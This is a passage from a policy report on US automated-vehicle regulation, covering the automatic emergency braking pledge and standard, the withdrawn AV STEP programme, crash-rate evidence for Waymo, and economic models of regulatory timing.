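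In several of the vehicle cases, policymakers were already working on the issue. China's February notice came before the Xiaomi crash. When NHTSA wrote to developers about emergency scenes, it was already drafting new guidance and had begun work on performance standards, as it noted in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Mullin had proposed a bill in July 2025 that would have made companies report unplanned stoppages and their effects on emergency services, according to his office's *Rep. Mullin Proposes Bill to Help Evaluate Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

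The Tempe crash is the best evidence that a death, an official investigation and a nearly finished proposal are not enough to produce a rule. NHTSA had raised the possibility of mandatory safety assessments in 2016 and had a template for them by the time the NTSB made its recommendation, but the agency did not issue a rule because it did not want one. When an incident does bring a rule forward by several years, that matters to the people the rule protects in those years.

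Dates can rule out some causes. California's regulations on driverless testing took effect on 2 April 2018, 15 days after the Tempe crash, but the state had approved them in February. A table of lags based on effective dates might wrongly count them as a very fast response to the crash. Dates cannot show what a government would have done without the incident, and a long lag does not prove that an incident had no influence, since rulemaking is slow even when officials are determined.

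The reasons officials give are better evidence, especially in an order such as the Cruise suspension, which had to set out the facts that justified it. Legislators can more freely link a bill to whatever is in the news, so comparing the text of their bills before and after the incidents is more revealing. Mullin's 2025 bill asked companies for data about stoppages, while the 2026 bill would require them to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and keep their cars away from emergency scenes. The incidents in between probably account for much of that change.

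## How well did the voluntary phase work?

Three voluntary schemes from the past decade had very different results. Carmakers kept a promise to fit automatic emergency braking to almost all new cars. Most developers of automated driving systems did not publish safety self-assessments, although NHTSA had invited them to. A federal oversight programme called AV STEP never opened, because NHTSA concluded that hardly anyone would join. Take-up is the easiest result to measure, but a scheme that every company joins can still do little for safety if its requirements are weak.

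### The safety self-assessments

In November 2019, two years after NHTSA's invitation to publish self-assessments, the NTSB counted 16, compared with 62 holders of California testing permits. At least 46 permit holders had therefore not published one, though all 62 had completed the state's compulsory paperwork.

The quality of the documents is harder to judge. The guidance listed 12 subjects but did not define a good answer, so each company decided how much to disclose. NHTSA told the NTSB that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information. If so, readers could not have used the documents to tell which company's vehicles were safer.

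Working through the assessments' 12 subjects may still have helped companies find gaps in their own preparations, though outsiders would not have seen this. The regulator, NHTSA, learned little from the assessments about failures on the road and had to make crash reporting compulsory in 2021 to get that information.

### The emergency braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver does not react. In 2016, 20 carmakers made a pledge to NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. They promised to fit the technology to at least 95% of their cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes) by the production year ending in August 2023. They also agreed to make it standard on heavier vehicles, up to 10,000 pounds, by the model year starting in September 2025, according to Automotive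 Report's *Fifteen automakers reach automatic braking goals this year*.

Each company reported its figures every year, and the magazine Consumer Reports helped monitor them. Four companies had met the target by August 2019, according to IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target*. The number rose to 10 in 2020, 12 in 2021 and 15 in 2022. The last five met it by the deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*.

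Five of the 20 companies were fitting automatic emergency braking to fewer than half their vehicles in 2020, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Chrysler, went from 43% in 2021 to more than 95% a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). Because the results named each company, buyers and journalists could see which ones were behind.

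IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, according to Government Fleet's *15 Automakers Now Meet Pledge to Install AEB on New Vehicles*. It based the estimate on research showing that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking had half as many rear-end crashes. This research is good evidence that the technology works but weaker evidence that the pledge did, since carmakers would have fitted some of these systems anyway. Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes-Benz met the target so early that the pledge probably made little difference to them. IIHS had also helped broker the pledge and had an interest in its success.

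The pledge set modest requirements for braking performance. It covered low-speed braking with a forward collision warning, according to an NHTSA progress report. Manufacturers themselves attested that their systems met the performance terms, Automotive Fleet reported.

### The binding standard that followed

Congress ordered a mandatory standard in November 2021, when 12 of the 20 companies had already met their target. NHTSA proposed the standard in June 2023 and issued it in May 2024 as FMVSS No. 127, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

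The standard applies to new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds and is much more demanding than the pledge. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and must detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Subtracting the IIHS estimate for the pledge from these figures would not show what the standard adds, because the IIHS estimate was a total over several years.

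The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider. In November 2024 the agency granted parts of the industry's petitions but left the standard largely unchanged. The Alliance's president called that a "disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers, raise prices and do little for safety. The association sued in January 2025. The new administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the standard. Harris and colleagues reported that the case was still on hold in April 2026.

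On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main compliance date from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, so the legal deadline was still 2029 in early December 2026, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA also asked for evidence on whether core parts of the standard are practicable and how often cars brake when they should not, so it could weaken the requirements as well as postpone them.

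NHTSA justified the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, pointing out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that the industry had been given more than five years. Both can be right about the facts, because the pledge put automatic braking in nearly every new car but did not commit manufacturers to making it work at motorway speed or at night.

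The tests do not show why performance fell short. The engineering may be harder than NHTSA assumed in 2024, or carmakers may have had too little reason to improve a feature that already met their pledge. The pledge did make low-speed braking close to universal by 2023, six years before the federal standard could require any braking system.

### AV STEP

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a program for developers of automated driving systems (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025). A company that joined would let the agency review its operations and would report on them regularly, with some of the information made public. In return, it could get exemptions from standards written for vehicles with a human driver. Companies whose vehicles already met the standards could also join.

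The usual route to an exemption limits a company to 2,500 vehicles without conventional controls. AV STEP's exemptions were valuable because they relied on a different legal power, which has no such cap. When NHTSA announced the plan in December 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) welcomed it as "finally, a plan" for national deployment.

Three months later, after studying the details, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) told NHTSA that the burdens would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. Participants would have to file quarterly reports and also report certain events as they happened, including traffic violations for which the police had issued no ticket. The association feared that a company might have to tell NHTSA within five days whenever one of its cars exceeded a speed limit.

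A company would also have to pay for much of its application, including a safety case and an independent assessor to examine it, before NHTSA set the conditions for that company and the number of vehicles it could run. NHTSA had given itself no deadline for deciding. The Alliance asked for a 180-day deadline, after which an unanswered application would count as approved.

Some of the objections concerned the legal system more than the cost. The programme's use of outside assessment departed from self-certification, and because the programme did not override state rules, participants would still need state permits. Makers of Level 3 cars had especially little to gain. Their cars have ordinary controls and already meet federal standards, so they need no exemptions, and the programme's rules on operational control appeared to exclude privately owned cars.

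Safety groups and unions disliked the programme for the opposite reason. The National Safety Council wanted it to be mandatory, arguing that unproven technology should not operate on public roads where conditions are unpredictable. The Transportation Trades Department, which represents transport unions, asked for mandatory standards and rigorous oversight before the government gave any endorsement.

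NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. The agency had meant to oversee "a substantial volume of ADS operations", but the comments suggested that participation would be "minimal", according to the notice of withdrawal quoted in Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The notice also cited disagreement over the independent assessors and how the programme would fit with state and local rules.

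NHTSA never opened AV STEP, so its forecast was not tested. Companies that hope to negotiate lighter terms also have reason to exaggerate a burden, which makes the programme's likely take-up less certain than the figures for the other two schemes. NHTSA had also made joining less attractive by expanding an existing exemption programme in April 2025 and announcing a faster process for general exemptions in June. Companies could now seek an exemption more quickly without accepting AV STEP's reporting duties, although they still faced limits on vehicle numbers. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA thought these newer initiatives served its objectives better.

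A month later, Duffy wrote to Congress proposing a pilot programme that would override state rules and asking lawmakers to "lift restrictive deployment caps", according to Holland & Knight (2026). Those are two of the main benefits companies wanted, and only Congress can grant them in full.

### Combining guidance and binding rules

The disagreement over AV STEP was typical of the field. Marchant and colleagues analysed the public comments on two federal proposals for automated vehicles, one from the last weeks of the first Trump administration and the other from the last weeks of the Biden administration. The organisations that commented were split about evenly between firm supporters of hard law and firm supporters of soft law.

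Commenters agreed more on combining hard and soft law. The study identified six hybrid models before reviewing the comments. Each had some support among the commenters, who also backed two models not on the original list. The study concludes that a hybrid is the most promising way to govern automated vehicles.

Comments show what organisations want, which helps predict what a regulator could get adopted, but they do not show which approach prevents more crashes. Organisations that support hybrids may also disagree about which parts should be compulsory. AV STEP was a hybrid, since companies could choose whether to join but would have had to accept NHTSA's conditions once they did. It drew objections from industry over the conditions and from safety groups because joining was voluntary.

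Germany and the UN forum chose the reverse arrangement, in which the duties are binding and guidance only helps authorities apply them. A company therefore cannot avoid a duty by declining to take part. The guidance covers details that are likely to change, and officials can revise it without amending the law.

### Why the braking pledge succeeded

| | Self-assessments | Braking pledge | AV STEP |
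|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Discuss 12 subjects | 95% of light vehicles by August 2023 | Conditions set for each company |
| Public tracking | Separate documents with no common measure | Yearly figures for each carmaker | Public reporting planned |
| Cost of taking part | Low | Moderate, for a technology already on sale | High |
| Threat of regulation | Weak after the 2017 guidance | NHTSA could write a standard, and Congress ordered one in 2021 | Weak |
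| Result | 16 companies by November 2019 | All 20 companies | NHTSA withdrew the proposal |

Most developers did not publish a self-assessment, even though doing so was far cheaper than redesigning a range of cars. The 20 carmakers had each signed up by name to reach a numerical target by a set date, and anyone could check their progress. Developers had made no such promise, and one that published a thin self-assessment, or none, had not missed any target.

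The effect of a regulatory threat is harder to isolate. After NHTSA dropped the idea of mandatory assessments in 2017, developers had little reason to expect a penalty for staying silent. The carmakers, by contrast, knew that NHTSA could set a braking standard if they failed. But the first four companies met their target two years before Congress ordered a standard, and the threat can hardly explain why they were so early. Stellantis made its big jump in the production year in which Congress acted, which was also the pledge's second-to-last year, so either the threat of a standard or the approaching deadline could explain its timing.

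A company that stayed out of AV STEP risked even less. If its vehicles met existing standards, it could keep operating them under state law without giving NHTSA the extra data. A credible plan to impose similar reporting on everyone might have given companies more reason to join, even if the program's paperwork stayed the same.

The technologies also differed. Automatic brakes were a proven product, and carmakers could count how many cars had them. Developers of driverless vehicles had no agreed measure of safe driving, so NHTSA could not have copied the pledge by adding a percentage and a deadline to its guidance. It could have set targets for simpler things, such as publishing crash numbers and miles driven in a common format.

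The pledge provides only limited evidence about soft law. Marchant and others recommend voluntary measures mainly for new technologies that regulators do not yet understand, but the most successful scheme covered a technology they understood well enough to standardise. Its advantage over a binding rule was speed, which was possible partly because its requirements were less demanding.

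## How much evidence does a binding safety standard need?

The carmakers' pledge to fit automatic brakes worked partly because anyone can check whether a new car has them. There is no equally simple check for safe driving, so a regulator that wants to make it compulsory must decide what would count as proof and how long to wait for it.

### The legal test

A US vehicle standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable, and be stated in objective terms, and each condition requires different evidence. Crash records can establish the need. Practicability depends on what engineers can build, and NHTSA has reopened that question for automatic braking. Objectivity requires a test that gives the same result no matter who runs it.

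A rule that vehicles must "drive safely" would fail the last condition, because it does not specify which roads and weather the vehicle must handle, what counts as a failure, or how many failures are too many. If a driverless car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it, one assessor might blame the braking and another the following driver.

NHTSA plans to test specific driving skills and, for each one, find metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes", according to the regulatory agenda quoted in Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The metrics matter because a car could pass a lane-changing test on a track and still crash often in traffic. To show that a test predicts safety, NHTSA needs crash rates to compare with the test results.

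NHTSA could, in theory, set an objective limit on deaths, such as fewer than 1.2 per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate in recent years. But manufacturers must certify a vehicle before they sell it, and they would have to drive an enormous distance to show that it met the limit.

### How many miles would be enough?

If a car's death rate is R per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is very close to e^(−Rn). The longer the car goes without one, the harder it is to believe that its rate is as high as R. To be confident at level C that the true rate is below R, a regulator needs that chance to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

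n = −ln(1 − C) / R

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0, divided by 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles). A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles. At 50% confidence, the requirement would be only about 58 million miles without a death.

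Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles of driving. US drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and an autonomous car would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its rate was lower.

This method comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation. The paper works through three versions of the problem using the 2013 rates for human drivers.

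| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

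The first row is the best case because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, so the second row requires billions of miles. The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars improved.

In 2016 even the first row looked impractical to meet. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By June 2026 Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its public data page, *Safety Impact*. Most of those miles came from a taxi service that regulators allowed before Waymo had this proof. If a rule had required 250 million death-free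 miles before public service, Waymo would have had no practical way to collect them.

That total does not settle the question about deaths. The 250-million figure applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo's page counts deaths together with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

### What the crash-rate studies found

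Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and its competitors mostly do not, so the evidence on crash rates is largely about Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Excluding motorways, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles and people drove about 222 billion. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

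Deciding which crashes to count was the hard part. Until 2025 companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would never report, but people leave around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. These judgements are subjective, but they have some support in the federal data, which show police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes.

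Fifty million miles is too few to show much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study period. Human drivers in the same areas would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same rate would have none about a third of the time by luck. The results for particular road users are just as uncertain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to 270% higher.

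Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's page now extends the comparison to June 2026 and reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three such crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the human benchmark. If the benchmark is exactly right, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. The same calculation for injury crashes gives 79% to 85%.

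Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a Waymo study of claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

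### Disputes about benchmarks and funding

In both main comparisons, Waymo has just over 80% fewer injury crashes, but the underlying rates are very different. The table shows injury crashes per million miles. The first pair of columns comes from Teoh and colleagues and the second from Waymo.

| Area | Humans, whole urban area | Waymo cars, police-reportable crashes | Humans, adjusted benchmark | Waymo cars, all reported injuries |
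|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cities studied | 1.49 | 0.28 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 0.39 | 2.49 | 0.86 |

Waymo raises the human crash rate by almost half to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo was not operating. They also left out injuries too slight for most people to report, which lowers Waymo's own rate.

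These choices could decide whether a company met a legal limit. Suppose a rule required at least 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every city. In San Francisco, Waymo would pass on its own benchmark (90% fewer) but fail on the other (76%). In Phoenix, it would fail on its own benchmark (71%) and just pass on the other (81%). A standard based on crash rates would have to specify the benchmark in as much detail as the limit.

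A binding standard would also have to specify what kind of human driver to compare the car with. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The UN rules require a car to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" driver, and a car could beat the average without reaching that level.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because almost half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable driverless crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimated that, in more serious crashes, empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often somebody was injured. Fewer injuries still benefit the public, though robotaxis could offset some of that benefit by adding traffic. Another limitation, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that Waymo's cars drove only on urban roads the company had already mapped.

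The funding is less of a problem than the source of the data. IIHS, which supported the study by Teoh and colleagues, is funded by insurers, who have an interest in fewer claims. But even that study relies on mileage from Waymo and on crash descriptions written by the companies. IIHS and Waymo are not fully separate either. Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind, and Waymo's page includes praise from IIHS's chief research officer. None of this makes the results wrong, and several methods give results in the same direction. But the best evidence for driverless safety depends on figures that no national rule requires Waymo to publish.

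### What crash reports can show without mileage

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. These counts do not show which technology is safer, because companies do not have to report how far the vehicles drove. The fleets also differ in size. Tesla's Autopilot recall covered about two million cars, while Waymo's school-bus recall covered about 3,000. Companies must report less serious crashes for automated driving systems than for Level 2 systems.

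Incident counts are equally unreliable as a guide to change over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of incidents involving automated vehicles rose slightly while the number per million miles fell, although neither trend was clear enough to rule out chance.

Researchers can still learn from the mix of crashes. Jang compared federal reports on driverless vehicles with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, while for human-driven vehicles the two were equally common. These results cover every company that reports, but they don't show how often the vehicles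 crash.

Towing data can also mislead. In the full set of reports, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, even though the other vehicle had usually hit the automated one while it was stationary. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. A regulator that used towing to judge how severe these crashes were would therefore overestimate their severity.

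A single crash report can reveal a cause that no crash rate would show. In 2025 the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious recent crashes. In the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a front wheel came off a car in Austin and the passenger suffered a minor injury. The driving software did not cause the crash. NHTSA designed crash reporting to find defects like this, and it can investigate them without mileage data.

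Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving, so that regulators can calculate crash rates. They also ask for standard codes for damage and injuries, because reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Requiring mileage reports would probably cost companies little, since they already know how far their cars drive. Regulators would learn more about companies other than Waymo from this data than from any further analysis of the existing reports.

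### How software updates weaken old data

Even a complete record may describe a car that has since changed. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, explain that further training changes a neural network's internal settings and therefore its behaviour, which makes earlier validation obsolete. An update meant to improve lane changes could also alter how the car responds to cyclists.

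An update probably doesn't make a car's earlier crash record completely obsolete, because successive versions share sensors, maps and much of their design. But anyone who adds up the miles driven by every version assumes that no update made the car much worse.

A company with a larger fleet can replace old evidence sooner. In the first half of 2026, Waymo added about 15 million driverless miles a month in its four longest-served cities. At that pace, a new version would need more than 16 months to cover 250 million miles, and the company would almost certainly have replaced it by then. Injury crashes would reveal a change much sooner. In a month, Waymo would expect about 58 at its human benchmark rate and about 10 at its own recorded rate, so a version no safer than human drivers would soon stand out. A company driving 100,000 miles a month would expect only one such crash every two or three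 months even at the human rate, so it would need a long time to detect the same change.

NHTSA has met the same difficulty in granting exemptions from its standards. It used to set one list of conditions for the life of an exempted vehicle, but found that a small, slow service in one neighbourhood could later expand into something quite different. Since June 2025 it has been able to base an authorisation on what the system can do at the time, and revise it as the system changes. Kalra and Paddock had recommended a similar approach to regulation in general, with pilot studies, scheduled reviews and requirements that change with the results.

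### Binding companies before the outcome data arrive

The mileage formula assumes that nothing is known about a car except how far it has driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher calls this assumption unrealistic, because no developer would put a vehicle on the road without already having reason to be confident in it. How much confidence safe driving then adds depends heavily on how strong those earlier reasons were.

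Suppose, as a simplification, that a car's death rate must be either half the human rate or twice it, and that the car then drives 100 million miles without a death. A regulator who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 86% sure that the car has the lower one. If earlier evidence had justified 90% confidence, the regulator should now be about 98% sure. Good engineering evidence can therefore partly substitute for a very large number of miles.

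Regulators can make companies produce that evidence by requiring a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, as the new UN rules already do. A company that wants to run taxis at night might have to show that its cars detect pedestrians in the dark, recognise when they have hit someone and then stay still. It would support each claim with track tests, simulations or records from supervised driving. The regulator could reject a weak claim, or penalise a company for making one without evidence, before anyone was hurt.

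This approach also makes better use of rare events. The incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian barely changed the crash rate, but it disproved any claim that the car could recognise a person trapped underneath. After a software update, the company can identify the affected claims and retest them, instead of waiting for hundreds of millions of new miles.

A regulator still needs to understand how the technology fails in order to know which claims to demand. Ullrich and colleagues think current methods fall short here. They do not expect formal proofs of safety for complex neural networks, and they warn that simulations differ from real roads. In the United States, a general duty to produce a safety case would probably also need new legislation, because vehicle standards must rest on objective tests.

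Critics of process rules, such as a requirement to submit a safety case, worry that companies could become better at writing safety cases without making their vehicles safer. The company wants approval, chooses the evidence and writes the argument, while the official reading it usually has less time and knows less about the system. Approving a safety case might also make officials slower to believe later reports of problems on the road.

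Crash reports give some grounds for this worry. Cruise's first written reports left out the dragging. Ordinary reports can also be incomplete. Jang found that in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the company's description didn't mention it. The companies had recorded the airbag in a separate field, so they had not hidden it, but an official who read only the description would have missed it.

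Audits and independent tests can reduce this risk, and so can requiring the safety case to include predictions that later data could contradict. If a company predicts that its cars will block an emergency vehicle no more than once in a million miles, a regulator with incident reports and mileage data can soon check. A safety case without such predictions would be hard to prove wrong, so a regulator would have good reason to send it back.

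## What does it cost to move too early or too late?

A regulator that imposes a duty before the evidence is complete may burden a technology that turns out to be safe, but waiting may leave people exposed to a dangerous one. A simple calculation shows which facts the decision should depend on.

### When is waiting worth it?

Let p be the chance that the technology is dangerous. Let D be the harm that a rule would prevent during the wait if it is, and L the loss from a needless rule over the same period if it is not. Suppose that waiting settles the question, after which the government can freely adopt the rule or repeal it. On average, waiting costs pD and acting now costs (1 − p)L. Acting now is therefore better when:

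pD > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (L + D)

If L is 1 and D is 9, the threshold is 10%. A government that estimates a 15% chance of danger should act, even though the rule will probably prove unnecessary.

Rules that impose little burden have much lower thresholds, even if they prevent less harm. Suppose a duty to report crashes imposes a burden of 0.01 units and prevents only 1 unit of harm, by helping the regulator find defects sooner. The threshold falls to about 1%. The American crash-reporting order imposes little burden, taking roughly the working time of ten people in total across about a hundred companies.

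Some harm continues after a rule takes effect. A recall can repair a car, but it can't undo a death or a permanent injury. D, the harm from acting too late, must therefore include all the later harm that an earlier rule would have prevented. If that raises D to 99, a rule with a burden of 1 on the same scale is worth adopting at a 1% chance of danger.

Rules can also be hard to undo. Let R be the further loss if a needless rule stays in force after everyone knows it is needless. Acting now then risks a loss of L + R. If R is 9, the threshold for acting now rises from 10% to 53%, so the government should wait unless it thinks the technology is probably dangerous.

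But waiting avoids R only if the government learns something. Suppose waiting has a chance q of settling the question, and the government would adopt the same permanent rule if the question stayed open. The threshold is then (L + qR) / (L + qR + D), which is 24% when q is 20%. If the government learns nothing, the threshold returns to 10%, because waiting only delays the same risk.

| Situation | Loss at stake if the technology is safe | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Act now if p exceeds |
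|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is easy to repeal | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Cheap reporting duty | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| Lasting harm | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Rule is permanent, and waiting settles the question | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Rule is permanent, and waiting has a 20% chance of settling it | 2.8 | 9 | 24% |

Climate economists have found a similar pattern. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and the risk of fast tipping favour early action.

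The figures in the table are invented, and nobody can measure p precisely for a new technology. The calculation also leaves out how the rule itself affects learning. A ban on driverless cars would prevent the driving that might show they are safe, whereas a reporting duty would help regulators learn faster.

### Two economic models with opposite advice

Economists writing about AI have reached opposite conclusions about delay, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

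Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns about this danger only over time, as each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, however few sectors use the technology. Slow adoption therefore sacrifices some output without slowing learning, and it limits the number of sectors that could be unable to switch back.

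One example assumes a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. The example also assumes that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because the future benefits are so large that a short delay reduces them little.

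Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm comes to light only when people use the technology, and that wider use reveals it sooner. The model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt it only if p were below b/d. If full use in the first period reveals any harm, and the planner can then withdraw the technology, adoption is worthwhile when:

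b − pd + δ(1 − p)b > 0, or equivalently p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Here δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the trial, and the last is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves safe. (Gans's draft prints the denominator as d − δb, but its payoff equation gives d + δb.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, counting the second period raises the chance of harm that the planner should tolerate from 25% to about 39%. At 35%, the planner would expect a loss in the first period but should go ahead to learn whether the technology is safe.

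If nobody can reverse adoption, Gans's model favours starting smaller. With the same numbers, a planner who put the chance of harm at 20% should begin at about 69% of full scale, and one who put it at 26% should begin at about 47%. Without any prospect of learning, the first planner should begin at full scale and the second should not begin at all.

Robotaxis are closer to Gans's reversible case. Regulators cannot measure crash rates until the cars drive in traffic, and they can take a fleet off the road quickly, as California did with Cruise. But the planner in Gans's model can react only after seeing a signal of harm, so the case for learning through deployment depends on reliable reporting, which Cruise did not provide.

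*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning through use and learning through time in one model, and assumes that nobody can reverse the technology's expansion. It recommends a speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would itself expand the technology, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go faster. A company with private evidence of danger may go slower. As evidence comes in, the regulator adjusts how much further expansion it allows.

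This policy provably gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or how strongly it favours expansion. In a version with a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The proof assumes that the company and society agree on which outcomes are better and differ only in how heavily they weigh gains and losses, so it would not cover a company that profits from the harm itself.

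### Standards written for human drivers

American vehicle standards show what happens when rules are hard to change. Most date from a time when every vehicle had a driver. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told ABC News (*Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026) that autonomous vehicles don't really need steering wheels, windscreen wipers or side mirrors.

Removing such requirements has taken years. In 2017 NHTSA began researching how 81 standards could apply to vehicles without a driver, and it eventually published the research in four volumes. In 2022 the agency rewrote its occupant protection standards so that delivery vehicles that carry no people no longer need a windscreen. Three years later it was still unclear whether such vehicles need windscreen wipers, according to *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous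 Vehicles* (Owens, 2025). Owens is a former acting head of NHTSA and now an executive at Nuro, which develops automated vehicles.

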